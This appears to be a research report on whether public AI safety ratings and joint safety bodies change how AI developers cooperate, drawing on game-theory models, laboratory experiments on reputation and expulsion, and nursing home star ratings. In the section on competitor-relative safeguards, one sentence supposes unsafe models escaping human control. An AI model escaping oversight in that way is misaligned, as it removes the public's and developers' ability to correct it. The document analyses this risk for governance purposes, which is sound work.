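An invented example combines several of these effects. Five AI labs, A to E, have safety levels of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A lab that joins a safety body receives warnings and advice, which raise its level by 1. Membership gives the lab a benefit of 3, while raising its own level by 1 before it applies takes an effort of 2.

Without ratings, the body cannot tell the labs apart and assumes each is average, which is 3. An admission bar of 3 therefore lets them all in. The labs end up at 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 20. No lab has a reason to improve first, because nobody would notice.

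Now a rater publishes the true levels, and the bar stays at 3. Labs A, B and C still qualify. Lab D is one level short, so it spends 2 to gain a membership worth 3. That raises it from 2 to 3, and membership then raises it to 4. Lab E would have to spend 4 to climb two levels, which is more than membership is worth, so it stays out at level 1. The total is still 20, but the least safe lab is now at 1 instead of 2.

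If the body lowers its bar to 2, D gets in without improving and ends at 3. E now needs to improve by only one level, so it spends 2, joins and also ends at 3. With a bar of 4, C would improve, but D and E would stay out.

| Ratings and admission bar | Members | Final levels, A to E | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings, bar of 3 | 5 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Ratings, bar of 2 | 5 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 21 | 3 |
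| Ratings, bar of 3 | 4 | 6, 5, 4, 4, 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Ratings, bar of 4 | 3 | 6, 5, 5, 2, 1 | 19 | 1 |

The same ratings can therefore make the least safe lab safer or less safe, depending on the bar. The labs would prefer to have no ratings, so they might well oppose ratings that would make them safer. After subtracting what they spend on improvement, they gain a total of 15 without ratings, 13 with ratings and a bar of 2, and 10 with ratings and a bar of 3.

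The result depends heavily on the value of membership relative to the cost of improvement. At a value of 3 and a cost of 2 per level, no lab will improve by more than one level. If membership were worth 5, E would improve by two levels to meet a bar of 3, and the total would reach 23 with no lab below 4. So a body whose warnings are valuable can set a higher bar without losing its weakest applicant.

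The effect of ratings also depends on the starting point. Without ratings, a bar of 4 would exclude every lab, because each looks like a 3, and the total would be only 15. Ratings would then widen cooperation, because A and B could prove that they qualify and C would have a reason to improve. Bank supervisors face the same problem in bad times.

The example also assumes that grades are accurate. If a lab could raise its apparent level by writing better policies, at a cost of 1 per level, D and E would do that to meet a bar of 3. All five labs would join, but their actual levels would be the same as without ratings.

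Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that members don't mind whom they admit. Suppose each member that enters at level 2 lowers every other member's gain by 0.5, through leaks or damage to the body's reputation. With a bar of 2, D and E both enter at that level, so A, B and C each gain 2 instead of 3. All three would vote for a bar of 3, which leaves E outside. The safest labs may therefore never choose the bar that is best for the least safe lab.

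### When the least safe lab sets the level for all

Which row of the table is best depends on how the labs' separate efforts combine to protect the public. The usual assumption is that efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this with two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when one lab discovers a defence that everyone can copy. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when a thief can steal a dangerous model from the least secure lab.

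Under the best-shot rule, all four rows are equally good, because A always ends at 6. If contributions add up, ratings with a bar of 3 make no difference. If safety is a weakest-link problem, they halve everyone's protection, from 2 to 1, while ratings with a bar of 2 raise it to 3. Some laboratory experiments suggest that expelling a careless member may encourage the others to contribute more. But expulsion is a poor response to a weakest-link problem if the expelled lab keeps building dangerous models without the body's warnings.

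Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) give some reason for optimism. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, they argue that people should free ride least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments supported this prediction. Someone who contributes less than the others cannot rely on them to make up the difference. That gives the weakest lab a reason to improve only if it cares about the shared danger and is able to reduce it. In the five-lab example, E lacks this reason because it considers only what membership is worth to itself.

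Labs may also not know what improvement would cost their rivals. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies a weakest-link problem, where the lowest contribution sets the common level, and each participant knows only its own costs. Several outcomes are possible, and even the best is inefficient. A lab that suspects another of having very high costs may see little point in doing more, since the other lab would still hold down the common level. Safety ratings would not remove this doubt, because they show how safe a lab is, not what it would need to spend to become safer.

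The other labs could pay the weakest lab to improve. With ratings and a bar of 3, E would have to spend 4 for a membership worth 3, leaving it short by 1. If A, B, C and D each contributed slightly more than 0.25, E would join and end at level 4. The total would rise to 23 and the lowest level from 1 to 4, which is better than any row in the table. However, each of the four would still prefer that the other three paid.

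## Models of AI developers that can see each other's safety

While theories of disclosure and partner choice apply to almost any firm, a few models deal specifically with how AI developers' behaviour changes when rivals or customers can see what they are doing. None includes a public safety rating, but most need only a small change to model the possible effects of one.

### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

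*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

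The table applies their formulas to two teams, each doing the best it can given what the other does. When *μ* is 2, the largest possible advantage in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 78% |
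| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team without this information chooses its precautions for an average race, but one that learns it is weak can catch up only by cutting precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by cutting precautions and still have some chance of success. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous because close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. The last column is an exception because capability matters little there and enmity is moderate.

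Knowing rivals' safety levels could be as dangerous as knowing their capabilities, because a team's safety level can reveal its capability. Teams in the model never observe each other's safety. But in the first column, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a rival that saw an accurate safety grade could double it to work out the team's capability. Grades would then make capabilities public, and the chance of disaster would rise from 33% to 42%. These figures are only a rough guide, because teams that expected a grade might choose their safety levels to mislead rivals. Real developers also learn a lot about each other's capabilities from released models, so a safety grade would probably reveal less.

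Visible safety could also restrain a race. Suppose two equally capable teams, with an enmity of 1, both keep their safety at 0.9. Each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.45. If one secretly cuts its safety to 0.8, it is sure to win and expects 0.8. But if the other sees the cut and matches it before the race ends, each expects only 0.4, so the first team does worse than if it hadn't cut. This restraint depends on the other team seeing the cut in time. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, and a developer could release a new model between editions. The second team might also respond by cutting to 0.7, which would start the gradual race to the bottom that Armstrong and colleagues fear.

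Enmity may matter more than information. When everyone's capability is public and *μ* is 2, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%, which more than offsets the added risk from what a grade might reveal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared discoveries as ways to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder trust. On this view, ratings would make the race safer if they led to joint work, but more dangerous if they left the excluded developers hostile.

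The model assumes a single race with a single winner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI development may have no finish line, and that companies entering a market late often do better than the first. Rivals who meet repeatedly also have more reason to cooperate, because each can retaliate later if the other doesn't.

### What a developer needs before it cooperates

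Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, study two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly or cut corners. A company gets *a* if both are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks its rival will be responsible with probability *p*, it should be responsible too when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

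Five conditions therefore favour cooperation. Askell and colleagues call them high trust (a high *p*), shared upside (a high *a*), low exposure (a *b* that is not too bad), low advantage (a low *c*) and shared downside (a low *d*). A public rating could strengthen or weaken each of them.

| Condition | How a rating could strengthen it | How a rating could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A good grade is evidence that a rival is careful | A bad grade breeds distrust, even if it is mistaken |
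| Shared upside | Customers buy more from an industry they can check | A top grade is worth less when rivals have one too |
| Low exposure | Customers reward a company that is careful alone | A candid company may look worse than a secretive one |
| Low advantage | A careless company loses business | Good paperwork can hide carelessness |
| Shared downside | Bad grades for everyone embarrass everyone | In a ranking, somebody comes first however careless they all are |

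Going by the last row, fixed standards, which the Future of Life Institute's panel uses, should support cooperation better than rankings. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 12 and *d* is 4. A company then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust is enough. Now suppose a rating costs a careless company 4 in lost business when its rival is careful. Then *c* falls to 8, and a company will cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure of its rival. If the rating only ranks the companies, two careless ones may lose nothing, so *d* stays at 4. But if the rater holds both to a fixed standard and each loses 4, *d* falls to 0, and any trust is enough. Fixed standards lose this advantage if customers have to buy from somebody and treat the grades as a ranking anyway.

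If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep a mistake from starting a cycle of growing distrust. Such forgiveness seems wise when grades rest on incomplete evidence. They also prefer companies to open up to each other gradually, so that none risks much at any stage. A public rating, by contrast, exposes a company all at once, without requiring its rivals to offer anything in return.

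The argument is conceptual, with no data on how companies behave. "Cooperation" here means that each company takes care in its own work, not that companies share warnings with rivals.

### Users who reward safe developers

Other models include customers and use evolutionary game theory, in which people and companies copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users meet developers whose products may be safe or unsafe. In a typical run, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer gains 0.4 from each sale but pays extra to make its product safe. Users can always buy, never buy, follow a free news outlet that guesses at random, or pay for one that investigates and is right 90% of the time.

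If everyone follows the better outlet, a safe developer makes a sale whenever the outlet is right, and an unsafe developer makes one whenever the outlet is wrong. If the outlet's accuracy is *q* and a sale is worth 0.4, safety is profitable only if (2*q* − 1) × 0.4 exceeds its extra cost. At a cost of 0.1, the outlet must be right more than about 63% of the time, and at 0.25, more than 81%. In the simulations, where users could also ignore the outlet, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25 or the outlet charged more than about 0.35. A fairly accurate rating could therefore make safety profitable even if its extra cost were more than half the value of a sale.

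But users do better to buy without checking once more than about 82% of developers are safe, given these payoffs and a charge of 0.1 for information. Unsafe developers then return, users start paying for information again, and the cycle repeats. Cooperation may also never take hold. In one run, it survived when half the developers started out safe but collapsed when only 45% did. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended with no safe developers and no buyers. Smaller simulated populations could escape that state because a few members kept trying new strategies at random.

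A follow-up paper, *Trust or Check?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about complacency. In its model, users and developers interact repeatedly, and trust means checking less often. If users trust developers completely, the developers can shift more and more risk onto them. A safety rating that everyone trusted without checking might have the same effect.

Someone must also have a reason to investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. Suppose a correct report earns 5, a wrong one loses 1, and a guess is wrong half the time. If all users follow the reports, investigating is worth 0.5 × (5 + 1) = 3 more than guessing, so a commentator will do it at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5. If only half the users follow them, it is worth 1.5 more. When investigating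 is worth its cost, developers make safe products even without an effective regulator, provided that a sale is worth more than the cost of safety. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models play all four roles. The simulated commentators again investigated when the reward was high enough, though this is weak evidence about people or companies.

The same logic applies to those who enforce safety rules. In the basic model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever users adopt a product, even if it doesn't enforce the rules. It therefore has no incentive to enforce them, and developers cut corners however large the official fine is. If users can see regulators' reputations and adopt products only when the regulator enforces the rules, the regulator does better by enforcing as long as enforcement costs less than 4. In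 the simulations, visible reputations could lead to safe products and trusting users when enforcement cost 0.5, but they were not enough when it cost 5. By analogy, buyers might need ratings of AI auditors as well as of developers.

In all these models, rewards come from outside the industry. Developers never exchange warnings or choose partners, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out both partner choice and much of the race between companies. The models therefore support the claim that ratings can make safety advantageous for developers, but they don't show that safer developers would then work together.

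### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' written policies already depend on how careful their rivals are. Developers often measure a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is a rival's model, a developer may conclude that a safeguard achieves little once the rival has released an equally capable model without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, found this idea, stated or implied, in at least six of thirteen published safety policies. The six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

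The conditions varied widely. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider loosening them if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 policy required it to rigorously confirm a rival's lapse, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Under Meta's policy, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind deleted a line that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept some comparisons with rivals.

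The idea has some appeal, since safeguards on one model do little good if a criminal can use a less protected one. Williams and colleagues reply that the criminal may not know about the less protected model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more harm with both models together. Accidents such as bad medical advice also increase with the number of people who use unsafe models. If five unsafe models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be nearly 5%, even though each company could call its own contribution small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the same concern that developers could collectively weaken their standards.

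The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached danger thresholds, and that some cited competitors' behaviour. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety policies across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had endorsed a coordinated slowdown in principle, but their proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

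### Could one low grade lower everyone's standards?

Suppose four equally capable developers have safeguards that deserve scores of 80, 70, 60 and 20, and a rater publishes those scores. If the first three have policies that only require them to stay above the weakest rival, they could all drop to 21. Without the rating, they would have trouble showing that the fourth developer's safeguards were so weak. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can rigorously measure even their own. A more accurate rating could therefore make it easier for developers to weaken their safeguards.

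A low grade is not enough evidence to meet the conditions in these policies. The policies concern particular models and dangers, while an overall F may reflect poor protection for whistleblowers or an unanswered questionnaire. An F for a developer whose models are far behind also does not justify leading developers dropping safeguards, because their own models would add new risks. Accurate ratings could prevent some mistakes by showing that a rival's safeguards are better than they looked. A company that drops a safeguard it once considered necessary may also find it harder to argue in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

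The opposing argument is that a low grade directs pressure at the company that earned it. Customers can avoid that company and keep buying from the others, which gives the others a reason to stay careful. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar claim in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He said the institute's safety index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and noted that more than half of them had answered its latest survey. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and all three companies with failing grades did not answer the survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the index penalises open models. A company may feel little pressure from a low grade if it and its customers reject the index's criteria.

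The effect of a lower rating depends largely on whether customers and governments compare developers with each other or with a fixed standard. A developer whose rating drops from 80 to 65 may still rank first, and so keep the customers who want the safest supplier. But if a large buyer requires at least 75, the developer loses that contract.

The four companies that weakened their pause pledges also had the four highest grades in the July 2026 index. This fits the worry that a lead over rivals lets a company relax, but it doesn't show that the grades played any part. Commercial pressure could explain the weakened pledges just as well, and only companies that had made such pledges could weaken them.

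Policies of this kind also make it riskier to exclude a low-rated developer from a joint safety body. In the five-lab example, a bar of 3 leaves the least safe lab outside at level 1. If the members' policies let them relax to just above the weakest rival, that lab's low level could lead them all to lower their own. The body could prevent this by holding its members to a fixed minimum whatever outsiders do, but members would then be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

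## Laboratory experiments on reputation, partner choice and exclusion

Models of cooperation rely on assumptions about how people respond to reputations, and laboratory experiments can test those assumptions. Most subjects are students who earn $20 or $30, so the results indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

### Two games about free riding

In a public-goods game, each player divides some money between a private account and a common pool. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) gave each of 16 players 10 experimental dollars a round. Every dollar in the pool paid 20 cents to each player, so contributing a dollar earned the group $3.20 but the contributor only 20 cents. Each player earned $32 if everyone contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed. If one player contributed nothing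 and the other 15 contributed everything, the free rider earned $40 and the others earned $30 each.

The other standard game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) used it to study large groups. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) gives the payoffs. A player who cooperated lost 50 points per partner, and each partner received 100. A player who defected lost no points and gave none. The table shows what a player earned from one partner in one round.

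| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50 | −50 |
| Player defects | 100 | 0 |

A player earns 50 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two cooperators each earn more than two defectors. Sending a warning about a new attack is a similar choice if the sender loses something by it and it mainly helps others.

Players in a repeated game have a reason to cooperate, since others may retaliate against a defector in the next round, but this is often not enough. When Cinyabuguma and colleagues had the same 16 people play 15 rounds with no way to exclude anyone, average contributions fell from 67% of the players' money in the first round to 8% in the last. The players could all see each other's contributions, so public records alone did not keep them cooperating.

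### Records and the freedom to choose

Rand and colleagues recruited people online and put them in groups of about 20. Each player was linked to some of the others and had to cooperate with all of these partners or none. In some groups the links never changed. In others, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs at random after each round, told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that member make or break the link between them. Cooperation declined in the fixed groups and in the 10% groups. In the 30% groups it stayed at around 60%, because players dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Jordan and colleagues suggest that some people cooperated to attract new partners, even when their current ones were mostly defecting.

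Losing partners also seemed to change people's behaviour. According to Harvard University (2011), players who started out uncooperative were twice as likely to become cooperative after others shunned them. That fits the prediction that ratings would push laggards to improve. But rejection may not entirely explain the change, since players gave up 50 points per partner to cooperate, and those with fewer partners therefore gave up less.

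These experiments gave players both information and a choice of partners. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* that letting players choose partners does not produce cooperation unless they know how others have behaved. The best evidence comes from an earlier experiment, summarised in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016). Players could always change partners, but the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices they could see. Cooperation fell from 50% to 20% when players saw none, but stayed between 50% and 60% when they saw the last three. Seeing five made no further difference. Another team reported that cooperation could survive without reputations, but Cuesta and colleagues object that players in that experiment still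 knew what their current partners had last done. AI developers that already work together learn about each other in the same way, so a public rating probably matters more for choosing new partners than for judging existing ones.

Information about past behavior can also fail to increase cooperation when people cannot choose their partners. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some saw only the outcomes of their own games, while others saw every outcome in the group. The extra information did not promote cooperation.

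In another experiment that Antonioni and colleagues describe, cooperation reached 80% to 90% when players could see a potential partner's last choice for free, but ended between 40% and 60% when they had to pay to see it. This is a modest argument for published scorecards over private investigations of each possible partner.

### Separate communities

Average cooperation rates can hide how people with poor records fare. In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) separately varied whether players knew everyone's past choices or only those of their own partners, and whether they could see who was linked to whom. The experiment had 364 participants, according to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*. Players cooperated about 30% of the time when they knew only their own partners' records, and 50% to 60% when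 they knew everyone's.

Showing players the network did not change the average level of cooperation. But when players could see both the network and everyone's record, the cooperators formed their own community and left the defectors to deal mostly with each other. Partner-choice theory predicts this assortative matching. AI developers have something like both kinds of knowledge, because scorecards describe their conduct, and membership lists and joint announcements show who works with whom. If the result carries over, ratings could increase total cooperation and still leave the low-rated developers in a separate group.

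How much such players lose is less clear. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* cites an analysis of nine experiments in which reputational information sometimes widened the spread of earnings, sometimes narrowed it and sometimes barely changed it.

Gallo thought the defectors had arguably brought their isolation on themselves. But he warned in the University of Cambridge's release on the study (2015) that the same pattern might be undesirable if people separated over something neutral, such as an accent. Some low safety grades raise this problem because they may reflect poor disclosure rather than carelessness.

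### Expulsion by vote

Cinyabuguma and colleagues also ran a version of their game in which players could vote to expel each other after every round except the last. A player who received votes from at least half the members spent the remaining rounds in a second group, with $5 a round instead of $10. Each person who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a fee worth about one real cent. In all, 128 students took part.

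In groups that had first played without voting, contributions rose from 83% to almost 98% by the twelfth round. Part of any such rise is automatic, because the average goes up when the lowest contributors leave. But 51 of the 52 players in these groups who kept their places throughout contributed more than they had without voting, and the other had always contributed everything.

The threat of expulsion seems to account for most of the increase in contributions. Contributions were already higher in the first round, before anyone had voted. Players who received a few votes, but not enough to expel them, contributed more afterwards. Other groups played the voting version twice, and in their second game they expelled only 1.25 players on average while contributions reached 100%. In the last round, when nobody could vote any more, contributions fell sharply in every version.

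Still, players had to carry out the threat of expulsion occasionally, because those with votes against them raised their contributions more when they had just seen someone else expelled. The threat also had what Cinyabuguma and colleagues call a "dark side". Players never learned to trust one another, so they stopped cooperating as soon as they were safe from expulsion. Cooperation declined much less at the end of similar experiments where players could talk to each other.

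In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel others only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Some groups also faced a vote on punishment after the tenth round, and this threat raised their contributions before the vote. A joint safety body that examined developers only when they applied would probably lose much of this effect.

Most expelled players soon contributed nothing in their new group. Each dollar contributed there still returned only 20 cents to each member, so contributing could raise the group's total earnings only if it had more than five members, and it never did. If everyone in that group contributed nothing, each earned $5 a round, while each of 14 full contributors in the original group would earn $28. Average earnings, including those of the expelled players, were still higher with voting than without it.

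### Coming back

A joint safety body could suspend a member instead of permanently expelling it. Solda and Villeval (2017), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, tested temporary exclusion with 208 people in groups of four. They reversed the usual public-goods game by starting with the money in a common pool, from which each player could take up to 20 units a round. Each unit left in the pool paid 0.4 to every member, so players earned 32 each if all four took nothing and 20 each if all four took the maximum.

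Two votes were enough to exclude a player, who then earned 10 a round and could watch the others play. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others, while in the rest the members chose a length of one to three rounds. Excluded players then returned automatically.

The threat of exclusion again made players take less immediately. In the first round, they took 12.1 units on average where exclusion was impossible and between 7.1 and 8.2 where it was possible. The behaviour of players who returned after being excluded varied much more.

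| Length of exclusion | Units taken before exclusion | Units taken on return | Group average on return | Returning players who voted to exclude everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, fixed | 16.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 39% |
| Three rounds, fixed | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 21% |
| One round, chosen by the group | 15.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 12.5% |
| Three rounds, chosen by the group | 14.9 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 42.5% |

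Players cooperated best after the group chose to exclude them briefly when it could have excluded them for longer. Solda and Villeval think these players saw the short exclusion as a sign of forgiveness. Players whom the group chose to exclude for the longest time hardly changed their behaviour, and many tried to take revenge. When the length was fixed, players could infer little from it, and three rounds of exclusion improved behaviour more than one after controlling for how the rest of the group behaved.

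The comparison between exclusion lengths that groups chose is weaker evidence than the comparison between fixed lengths, because the groups that chose short exclusions were also taking less from the pool. Returning players may have found it easier to cooperate in those groups. Short exclusions still look better in regressions that control for the group's behaviour.

Exclusion was less successful for the group as a whole than in the earlier experiment. Average earnings were 21.9 a round without exclusion, 21.6 with one-round exclusions and about 22.5 in the other two versions. Only the drop to 21.6 was statistically significant. The players who remained did gain, earning about 25 or 26 a round. Members of a joint safety body who judged a suspension by their own results could therefore think it had worked when it had only shifted losses to the suspended member.

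### Bought reputations

The records in these experiments were accurate, but Antonioni and colleagues tested what happens when people can spend points to improve their record. They had 140 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 20 and let them change partners. Two players who cooperated earned 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and players otherwise earned nothing. Each player displayed a score from 0 to 5, the number of times they had cooperated in their last five choices. The score was always accurate for 60 of the students, but the other 80 could spend 4 points per step to change theirs for one round.

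Average cooperation was about the same in both versions. But roughly 40% of the players who could buy a better score did so regularly. These cheats cooperated less than the others and usually displayed a score of about 3, which made them look like everyone else. Even after paying for their scores, they earned more than the honest players and about as much as people did when all scores were true, so the honest players bore the cost of the fraud. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.27 to 0.37.

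The price of a false score probably explains much of this. Players paid 4 points to raise their score by one step, while a defector who kept one more cooperative partner gained 10. In a trial session where each step cost 9 points, very few players bought any. For AI developers, replacing ratings of written policies with audits would make a false score harder to get. Players were also less willing to accept new partners when scores might be false, so an unreliable rating could make it harder for a developer that had earned its good grade to join others in cooperating.

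### Ratings by partners

Partners often know things an outside rater does not, but may not want to report them. In *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2020) found that most players reported what their partners had done. But in his thesis, Nesterov found that players rarely did so when reporting cost them something.

Nesterov also compared subjective ratings with free-form written reviews in experiments at Durham University in 2021. Both raised cooperation, and reviews raised it significantly more. Unlike a single score, a written review can explain why a partner was rated poorly. Safety scorecards that publish their reasons may therefore be more useful to possible partners than letter grades alone. However, the players in these experiments rated people they had dealt with themselves, while scorecards come from outsiders.

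### How far the results apply to AI developers

The biggest difference between the experiments and AI safety ratings is that players' records showed whether they had cooperated, while a safety grade shows little about how a developer treats its rivals. Players could improve an accurate record only by cooperating. The experiments therefore support rating developers on how they treat their partners more directly than they support the existing safety ratings.

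Players also had many possible partners and could easily replace a bad one. AI developers have few frontier companies to choose from, so they would probably be slower to exclude each other. They can also be more selective than players who had to treat all their partners alike. A developer could keep warning a low-rated rival about new attacks but refuse to let it test an unreleased model.

The collapse in the last round suggests that the threat of exclusion would be weakest among AI developers when the danger was greatest. Developers do not know when their dealings with each other will end, but a company that expects to build a decisively better system within months has less reason to care about losing its rivals' help next year.

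It is unclear how larger stakes would change these results. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed their game so that players who cared only about money, and knew the others did too, would never vote to expel anyone. Players did vote to expel others, probably partly out of annoyance at free riders. Company boards may be less easily annoyed than students, and competition law may make them wary of acting together against a rival, so their threats to expel might be less credible. But a serious leak could cost them far more than a free rider cost any student.

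Finally, the excluded players could not harm the people who excluded them, whereas an excluded AI developer could still build a dangerous model. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that expulsion does not work when a group cannot keep outsiders from enjoying a benefit, such as clean air.

Some experiments come closer to the AI case by using the weakest-link rule. Solda and Villeval describe one in which the lowest contributor was automatically excluded. This greatly increased efficiency, but by less than in games where contributions added up or only the highest one counted. In another, a manager with imperfect information could replace team members, and fear of replacement increased cooperation only while the threat lasted. In both games, however, the weakest member could no longer affect the team after leaving it.

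## Field studies of star ratings and public report cards

Unlike players in a laboratory game, real organisations can respond to a rating by hiring better staff, falsifying their records or turning away customers who might lower their scores. American nursing homes are the most useful example for AI safety ratings, because hospitals use the ratings to help decide which homes to work with.

### How nursing homes get their stars

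Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has given nursing homes between one and five stars since December 2008. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the method in *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023). CMS starts with a home's star rating for health inspections. It adds a star if the home has five stars for staffing and subtracts one if the home has one star for staffing, then does the same for a set of quality measures. A home with one star for inspections can gain at most one more, because CMS does not want the other scores to outweigh serious problems that inspectors found.

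| Inspections | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The three parts differ in how easily a home can manipulate them. Inspectors arrive unannounced and spend several days in the home. Staffing scores now come from payroll records. The quality measures come from mixed sources, as CMS's *Care Compare Five-Star Ratings of Nursing Homes* (2026) shows for one home in New York State. Medicare's bills record how often residents go to hospital, but the home itself reports how many have bad falls.

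A nursing home's inspection stars depend on how it compares with others in its state. The best 10% get five stars and the worst 20% get one. Under CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 100 penalty points would get one star in Alabama and three in Illinois. A one-star home that improves can therefore stay at one star if other homes in its state improve as much. The quality measures are closer to a fixed standard. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, CMS raises the thresholds every six months by half of the recent improvement in scores, so homes that improve together can still gain stars.

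### Patients and prices

The detailed figures behind the stars had already been public for six years, with little effect on where patients went. In *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) could therefore use the switch to stars to test what a simple summary added. They studied 2.3 million admissions to about 16,000 nursing homes between 2005 and 2010. After the stars appeared, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4%. Homes in between saw little change.

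Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, in *Consumer Response to Composite Ratings of Nursing Home Quality*, compared homes just above and just below a star boundary, which should be nearly identical apart from the star. They found that an extra star brought more admissions, though the size of the increase depended on how many stars a home already had. Hirth and Huang (2015), in *Quality Rating and Private-Prices*, found that top-ranked homes raised their prices for private patients by 3.8% to 7.5% more than bottom-ranked ones.

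So a rating can create commercial pressure even when it adds no new facts. But Hirth and Huang found stronger price effects where patients had more homes to choose from. Customers for frontier AI models have only a few suppliers, which probably weakens the pressure from a safety grade.

### Hospitals choose their partners

Hospitals send many patients to nursing homes to recover. They used to have little financial reason to care what happened next, but since 2012 Medicare has penalised hospitals whose patients return too often. Many hospitals and doctors have also formed accountable care organisations, groups that share in the savings, and sometimes the losses, on their patients' care. Because a bad nursing home can now cost them money, hospitals have drawn up lists of preferred homes, which they show to patients but cannot require them to follow. By 2018 most accountable care organisations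 had a network of preferred homes, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation.

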